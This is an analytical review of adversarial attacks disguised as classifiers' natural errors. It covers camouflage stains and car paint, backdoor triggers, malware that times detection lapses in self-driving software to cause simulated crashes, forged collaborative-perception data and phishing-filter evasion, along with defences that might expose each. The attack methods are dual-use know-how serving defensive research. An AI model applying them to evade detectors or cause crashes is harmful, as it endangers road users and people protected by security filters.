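The word "natural" can describe the whole picture, the change that an attacker made to it, or the classifier's mistake. A picture can look like an ordinary photograph to people. A visible change can look like dirt, wear or decoration. And the wrong label can be one that the classifier often gives to similar pictures. An attack can have any of these properties without the others:

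| Attack (invented examples) | Picture looks ordinary | Visible change has an innocent explanation | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible pixel changes turn "terrier" into "truck" | Yes | No visible change | No |
| Painted stains turn "street sign" into "barbershop" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A garish patch turns one terrier breed into another | No | No | Yes |
| An unaltered terrier gets the label of a similar breed | Yes | No visible change | Yes |

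If the defender looks at the label, a convincing stain won't hide an absurd one.

In 2020, Duan, Ma and colleagues, in *Adversarial Camouflage*, designed an attack called AdvCam that makes large changes look like stains, snow, price tags or wood grain. It adjusts a chosen part of the picture to satisfy several demands at once:

$$L = (L_{\text{style}} + L_{\text{content}} + L_{\text{smooth}}) + \lambda L_{\text{attack}}$$

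The first three terms penalise texture that differs from the chosen style, loss of the original content and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises failure to produce the wrong label. Raising $\lambda$ makes the attack succeed more often but makes the image look somewhat worse.

Duan and colleagues asked 130 people online whether attacked pictures looked natural and realistic. Participants said yes for 80.7% of AdvCam pictures, 77.3% of pictures with small pixel changes and 19.0% of pictures with an obvious adversarial patch, so they accepted AdvCam's large changes about as readily as small ones. However, they saw no unaltered pictures, so we don't know whether ordinary photographs would have scored higher than 80.7%.

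The labels were much less convincing. AdvCam made classifiers label a revolver "toilet tissue", a minivan "traffic light" and a stained street sign "barbershop". In the test with human judges, the attack had to get mailboxes classified as entertainment centres and rubbish bins as robins. An analyst who saw these labels beside the pictures would find them strange, however natural the stains looked. The researchers had chosen most of these targets themselves, and an attacker could choose more common confusions. The results show that a natural-looking change doesn't always cause a mistake typical of the model, though it still can.

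Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) optimised appearance more directly in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*. They designed paint patterns for cars, meant to fool both people and networks that locate objects in street scenes. They first matched the car's colours to its surroundings in a driving simulator, then changed the pattern to draw the networks' attention away from the car. During this second step, a program trained on 5,000 ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o kept the pattern looking natural.

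Volunteers gave the pattern an average naturalness score of 6.0 out of 10, while older attack patterns scored between 2.4 and 6.1. GPT-4o rated the painted car more natural than the original, at 5.9 against 5.2. In the simulator, the pattern lowered four networks' accuracy in finding cars from 0.48–0.61 to 0.12–0.28 (on a scale of 0 to 1). Without the terms that kept the pattern looking natural, accuracy fell further, to 0.04 instead of 0.12 for one network, but GPT-4o's naturalness rating dropped to 3.8.

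Neither set of scores shows whether the mistakes were typical of the network. In an illustration of the attack, the network labels the painted car "bench", which would be an unusual error. Missing the car completely might resemble an ordinary error, but the accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases. The attack was also less reliable outside the simulator. When Xie and colleagues stuck printed patterns on a toy truck, one network's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.80, while another's rose from 0.74 to 0.84.

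Written labels may come closer to combining all three resemblances. A handwritten label is an ordinary thing to find on an object, and CLIP tends to read words in a picture and mistakenly name the object after them. Jia and colleagues tested hardened versions of CLIP on photographs of objects with misleading labels stuck on, and the models identified only 32% correctly. Nobody seems to have compared these errors with the ones CLIP makes on labels that no attacker added.

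### What human inspectors notice

*Hide and Seek*, the largest study of how attacks look to people, covered 20 attacks on six image collections. Computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with about 30,000 judgments. One group saw each suspect image beside its original and judged whether the two looked identical. A second group saw three benign images from the same collection and judged whether each suspect image was benign. A third group made the same judgment without reference images.

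| What inspectors could compare with | Attacked images flagged | Benign images flagged | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The original image | 75.9% | 5.23% | 70.7 points |
| Three benign images | 62.2% | 12.46% | 49.7 points |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.70% | 44.2 points |

The difference between the two rates was smallest for inspectors with no references, so they were the worst at telling the groups apart. They were simply more suspicious of everything than inspectors with three benign images.

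The averages overstate how well people spotted altered inputs. Half of the attacks were backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the model so that it responds to a trigger in the picture, and many of the triggers were conspicuous patches. Inspectors who had three benign images for comparison caught 89% of the patch backdoors but only 49% of the attacks that add faint noise to an image. The hardest attack to see was a backdoor triggered by a slight warping of the picture. Inspectors with comparison images flagged it 17.8% of the time, only about five percentage points above the average rate for benign images.

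An unaltered picture has no separate original for inspectors to compare it with. When one backdoor used a photo filter as its trigger, inspectors noticed the filter 98.6% of the time with the original beside it, but no more than 39% of the time without it. Inspectors should therefore flag an unaltered picture that a model misreads about as often as any benign picture of its kind. They flagged less than 5.5% of benign ImageNet photographs in all three conditions. In one collection of digits on coloured backgrounds, they flagged 30.3% of benign images with references and 48.8% without them, because many of those images looked odd. An attack is easier to hide in a collection where ordinary images already look suspicious, unless the defender can investigate them all.

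The students saw the images but not the classifier's labels. Seeing the labels too would have helped an inspector with AdvCam's mailbox, but not with a confusion between similar breeds. The study also didn't separate benign images that were misclassified from those classified correctly, so it can't show whether people find natural errors more suspicious.

### What could still expose these attacks

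When a picture contains no evidence of an attack, a defender has to look at how it arrived and what happened afterwards. Repetition is the easiest thing to check, and an attacker will want to reuse a picture that reliably fools the model. The defender can store a fingerprint of every picture later found to be misclassified, and of those in public collections such as ImageNet-A. Attackers can crop or recolour a known picture to avoid a match, but the edit may leave traces or lead the model to label the picture correctly.

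A defender can also collect the known errors and retrain the model on them. This should work best against pictures from a fixed collection, since the attacker would have to find other pictures that fool the retrained model.

Attackers without a copy of the model have to test their pictures on the live system. Suppose a website's filter misses 5% of forbidden pictures and the site bans anyone whose picture it catches. An attacker who tries pictures at random has a 5% chance of success before the first ban, and needs about 20 accounts on average. Practising privately on a similar model helps only to the extent that its errors carry over to the filter. In 2019, more than 90% of the errors selected from ResNet-50 carried over to other models. The same pictures would fool the largest Perception Encoder 7.4% of the time, or about once in 14 attempts.

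Even an attacker who practises in private can reveal themselves by sending too many pictures that the model misclassifies. With a natural error rate of 5%, the chance that five unrelated pictures are all misclassified is about one in three million. To match the natural rate, the attacker would have to send about 19 correctly classified pictures for each misclassified one. This check needs the true labels, and it can flag innocent customers, since someone who has a dirty lens or photographs only dragonflies may also send a long run of misclassified pictures.

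Context can show that a label is wrong without showing whether an attacker caused the error. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a swimming alligator that classifiers labelled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames. A system that receives video, or can request a second photograph, could detect the inconsistent labels. In other settings, a person may catch the error later. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if a driver makes a traffic camera misread a number plate, the only result may be that a person reviews the photograph, and that a bank can reverse a payment if a teller sees that the amount doesn't match the cheque.

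The hardest attacker to expose is one who needs only one error, privately finds an image that causes it, and submits that image once from an account with an ordinary history. Even if someone later discovers that the label was wrong, the image and the sender's record will look the same as they would after a natural error.

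## Evidence from driving systems and security products

The camera software in a self-driving car sometimes briefly fails to detect a nearby object, and the rest of the car's software tolerates these lapses. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) designed an attack to look like them. They first measured the system's natural errors, then used those measurements to set the attack's limits, which makes this the clearest deliberate use of error camouflage in published research.

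### An attack kept within natural lapses

Jha and colleagues attacked Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator with two cameras and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. An object detector draws a box around each vehicle or pedestrian in a camera image. A tracking program then combines the boxes from successive images to estimate where each object is going. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already installed malware that could alter the camera images. The malware caused the software to lose track of an object or predict that object's path incorrectly.

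To measure natural errors, the researchers drove a simulated car by hand for ten minutes and recorded how many images in a row the object detector failed to box a pedestrian or vehicle reasonably accurately. Short lapses were common, and longer ones became steadily rarer. They also recorded how far each box's centre was from the true centre, which roughly followed a bell curve. They limited the attack's lapses to the 99th percentile of natural lapse lengths, and let it move a box in each image by at most one standard deviation of the natural position error.

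The malware also chose when to act, based on the distance and speed of the nearest object. Jha and colleagues compared it with two kinds of random attack:

| Attack | Emergency braking | Crashes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen timing | 640 of 851 runs (75.2%) | 299 of 568 runs (52.6%) |
| Random timing, same scenarios | 230 of 851 runs (27.0%) | 29 of 568 runs (5.1%) |
| Random timing, target and effect, in mixed traffic | 3 of 131 runs (2.3%) | 0 of 131 runs |

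The crash column excludes runs in which the attack made the car brake for an object that was not in its path, since there was nothing to hit. The simulator could not continue at very short distances, so the researchers counted any run in which the safety margin fell below 4 metres as a crash, and some of these were near misses. The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the timing of the attack, and choosing the moment made crashes about ten times as common.

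The car crashed in 83% of the runs with a pedestrian in its path and 22% of those with a vehicle. The LiDAR registered vehicles from farther away than it did pedestrians, so the attack had to mislead the camera for longer to hide a vehicle. A typical attack lasted 14 images (just under a second) when hiding a pedestrian and 48 images (about three seconds) when hiding a vehicle.

### Single images and sequences

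Jha and colleagues wrote that the attack and the object detector's natural noise "are from the same distribution". The limits they set on the attack don't establish this, because they rule out only extreme values. Suppose every lapse in an attack is longer than 90% of natural lapses but stays within the 99th percentile. A defender who flags lapses in that range will flag every attack lapse but only 9% of natural ones, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.91. The malware chose the shortest lapse that would create a hazard, so the lengths depended on the traffic, and there is no reason to expect them to follow the natural distribution.

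The position errors don't match exactly either. If the attack moves a box by one standard deviation and the natural error remains, the result is the same bell curve with its centre shifted by that amount. The total variation distance between the two curves is

$$2\,\Phi(0.5) - 1 \approx 0.38$$

With equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images, a detector that examined one image at a time could therefore be right at most 69% of the time. This limit would make the attack fairly hard to detect if it needed only one image.

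It needs several, however. The tracking program assumes that errors fall evenly on both sides of the true position, so it largely averages them out. To change the estimated path, the attack has to push the box the same way in image after image, usually for 4 to 20 images. In a bell curve, the chance of an error of at least one standard deviation in a given direction is 0.159. If errors in successive images are independent, the chance of ten in a row is

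$$0.159^{10} \approx 10^{-8}$$

or 1 in 100 million. It is 1 in 50 million if the run may go in either direction. At 15 images a second, a defender who watched one object continuously would expect such a run in a given direction about once in three months. A run of four would occur about every two minutes. On this assumption, the shortest attacks could pass for noise, but the longer ones would stand out clearly.

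But successive natural errors are not independent. A shadow or a parked van that hides part of a pedestrian affects many images in a row. Suppose that after one large error, the next is also large and in the same direction 90% of the time. The chance of ten such errors in a row is then $0.159 \times 0.9^9$, or about 1 in 16. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between 1 in 16 and 1 in 100 million, and finding it requires measurements of real sequences. Jha and colleagues measured how long lapses lasted, but for position errors they reported only the distribution in single images. Their ten minutes of driving would also have been too short to measure rare runs.

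The researchers did not report testing the attack against an intrusion detector. They inferred that it would evade one because each position error stayed within one standard deviation, but they expected a detector to flag a failed attack when the hidden object reappeared. Comparing the camera and LiDAR outputs might have revealed the attacks on vehicles, since the LiDAR could still register a vehicle that the camera had lost. The comparison could fail for a distant pedestrian. If the LiDAR had not yet registered the pedestrian and the attack hid them from the camera, there would be no mismatch to detect.

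An attack's timing is harder to detect than the errors it causes. An attacker could replay a natural error exactly and still cause a crash by choosing a dangerous moment. After a single crash, an investigator would see an ordinary error at an unlucky time. A company with a large fleet could check whether errors happen more often than expected when a car needs to brake, but it would need many incidents. Jha and colleagues add that an attack can succeed even if the defender detects it, because the alarm may come too late for the car to stop.

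### Faulty sensors and lying cars

Defenders are better off when they can compare observations that the attacker doesn't control. In collaborative perception, nearby cars share LiDAR data so that each can see past obstacles. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who controls one of the cars and sends false data to add a vehicle that isn't there or hide one that is. The attacks succeeded in at least 86% of simulated scenarios when cars shared raw or partly processed LiDAR data.

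In the defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed, each car also shares a map that marks the road as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving car looks for contradictions, such as a vehicle detected on a stretch of road that another car marked as free. They reported that this caught 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Broken down by attack, the detection rates were between 81% and 84% for their own attacks and 100% for an older one that filled the scene with dozens of false objects.

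Perception software also misses or invents objects when nobody is attacking it, and these faults produce the same contradictions as attacks. The researchers counted flags on natural faults as correct, so their system detects errors whether or not an attack caused them. Across whole scenes, it caught 80% to 85% of errors, attacks and natural faults combined, in the tests with added vehicles but only 38% to 43% in the tests with hidden ones. The rate for hidden vehicles was low mainly because many natural faults lay beyond the range of the maps. Most false alarms came from real objects that the software had found but outlined inaccurately.

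Other ordinary imperfections reduced the detector's accuracy. When Zhang's group randomly delayed LiDAR scans by a tenth of a second, the detection rate for added vehicles fell to 60%. Small objects caused more false alarms, because a slight disagreement between maps can be as large as a pedestrian. The false-alarm rate was 14.5% in tests with fabricated pedestrians, compared with about 2% for vehicles.

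A contradiction does not show whether the other car lied or had a faulty sensor. The receiving car should be cautious either way, so the difference hardly matters until someone has to decide whether to exclude the other car from the network. If attacks are rare, most contradictions will have innocent causes, as in the earlier base-rate examples. An attacker who fabricates objects only occasionally may also pass for a car with a poor sensor.

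A fabricated object has to be close to the victim to cause a crash or hard braking, which makes it harder to disguise as a natural error. Natural contradictions are rare at that range, since more than 80% of the false alarms occurred over 60 metres from any honest car. The honest cars' maps also covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres.

An older detector that worked on each car's data separately was easier to fool. It looked for laser points in places that a solid object should have blocked, and it detected one attack 77.7% of the time, with 3.9% false alarms. When the attacker reduced the number of these impossible points, detection fell to 63.8% and false alarms rose to 14.7%. With no impossible points, the detector did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The attacker imitated a real vehicle rather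 than a perception fault, so the result shows how easily an attacker can satisfy a known physical rule but provides little evidence about attacks that resemble natural errors.

### Checks across time and sensors

Two recent reviews describe how researchers now test such defences. Both have titles beginning "SoK", short for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for reviews in computer security. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 121 papers on self-driving cars, drones and ground robots. Researchers have tested several kinds of consistency check:

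| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Camera images over time | An object or label that changes implausibly between images |
| Scene context | An object that doesn't fit its surroundings |
| LiDAR physics | Points that a solid object should have blocked |
| Movement | A path that is too jerky or physically impossible |
| Several vehicles | Observations that contradict each other |

These checks work because many attacks are imprecise or succeed only in some images. According to the review, they work only if the defender can also separate the attack's errors from benign variation. One attack in the review projects a pattern onto an object only in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors. Jha and colleagues likewise kept their attack short so that the defender could not estimate the distribution of its errors.

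Long attacks are easier to notice and also harder to carry out. Driving software usually ignores an object that appears in only one image, so an attacker often has to sustain an error across images. The review cites an experiment with software that predicts other vehicles' paths, in which misleading the software over six successive steps was much harder than misleading it once.

Comparing sensors is the most obvious defence against an attack on one of them, but few researchers have tested it. In the 2025 review, only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation were tested against a system that combined sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found that 7 attacked such a system and only 15 included real-world tests. They also found that researchers often recommended adding sensors without checking that this would stop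 the attack.

An example from Khan and colleagues shows that agreement between two sensors is weak evidence if an attacker can influence both. They added a pedestrian to a recorded street scene, placing the image and a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same position. The perception model detected the fake pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene. Because they edited the recorded data directly, the example does not show that an attacker could produce both signals on a road.

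None of the 48 studies examined an attack that slowly makes perception worse, which a defender might mistake for a dirty lens or an ageing sensor. No one appears to have tested these consistency checks against an attack that, like Jha's, keeps its errors within the range measured for natural lapses.

### What filters in use fail to catch

Filters for phishing, spam and malware face real attackers every day, so they should offer better evidence of what attackers do. Most laboratory attacks use gradients to find the most effective changes to an input. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined a commercial deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which are websites that imitate a trusted brand to steal passwords.

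In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which the company's experts had to review by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades. They attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. They found no sign that anyone had used gradients, in these pages or in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

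The researchers studied only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed any attack page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless. This gap matters for error camouflage because the malware attack by Echauz and colleagues aimed for confident errors of this kind. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove that attackers never use gradients. They called this a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to give.

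Later papers have not provided the missing evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese's group in repeating that there is no concrete evidence of gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested attacks on a malware detector in commercial use, but the attackers were researchers. The paper suggests that a real attacker might instead try random changes until one works. An attacker can camouflage errors without gradients, so the absence of gradient attacks would not rule out camouflage.

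Attackers may have little need to make their inputs resemble a detector's natural errors. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past detectors in as few attempts as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 attempts, respectively. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) studied 1,300 ready-made kits for building phishing sites, collected between 2020 and 2023. Most used simple and highly predictable methods, which made their pages easier to detect. An attacker who planned to hide among a filter's natural errors would avoid such predictable methods.

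Simple evasion often works for long enough to be useful to attackers. *PhishLang* (2024) tested Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites, on phishing pages that the paper's own detector had found. Of 306 pages that used scripts to avoid detection, Safe Browsing initially detected 35%. After the researchers reported the missed pages, the figure rose to just over 70% within a week. The true initial figure may be lower, since the test included only pages that the researchers' detector had caught.

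The natural errors of commercial systems are also hard to study from outside. Apruzzese's group describes Facebook's four-layer spam filter. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many messages. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which layer blocked a message or why, let alone which errors the filter usually makes.

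### Deliberate evasion or an ordinary false negative

Analysts can often see what confused a filter, but they can't tell from that whether the sender meant to confuse it. Some of the pages in the phishing study had blurred logos. A criminal might have blurred a logo to defeat a program that compares logos, or might just have copied a poor image. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, used a set of 100 such pages and acknowledged that they couldn't be certain about the tactics without asking the attackers.

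Yuan and colleagues showed some of these pages to volunteers, who recognised them as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The volunteers knew they were looking for phishing, so people in daily life would probably catch fewer. Still, the features that helped these pages past the filter seem to have made them less convincing to people. A phisher has to deceive the victim as well as the filter, which limits how freely they can copy the filter's natural errors. But three of the four alterations that the researchers designed themselves produced pages about as convincing as unaltered phishing. The fourth, which added typing errors, was easier to notice.

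Evidence from email is similarly ambiguous. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted ten ways of obscuring the text in 386 phishing emails. A spam filter tended to rate messages as less suspicious if they put their text in an image or used an encoding called Base64. But companies also send advertisements as images, and ordinary mail programs use Base64 for harmless reasons, so finding either in an email that passed the filter does not show that the sender chose it to evade the filter.

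Evidence from outside the misclassified input is more useful. The code of a phishing kit can show that its author built in ways to avoid detection. A log of someone submitting the same file many times, changing one detail each time, would also be strong evidence. Analysts seldom have either when they review a single page or file. No published study appears to have measured how often analysts can tell deliberate evasions from ordinary false negatives in a mixed set where the cause of each is known.

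There is no confirmed case on record of a real attacker using error camouflage. Published lists of attacks on AI systems can suggest otherwise because they include demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. It set aside a category of attacks by academics who meant no harm, although some of those attacks targeted systems in actual use.

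Two plausible explanations for the lack of known cases may both be true. Attackers who can get past a filter with a blurred logo have no reason to study its errors, which probably explains why most phishing doesn't imitate them. But if an attack did resemble an ordinary error, the analyst who found it would probably record it as one. The lack of cases is therefore good evidence that imitating a model's errors is not a common, easily recognised tactic, but much weaker evidence that nobody has done it.
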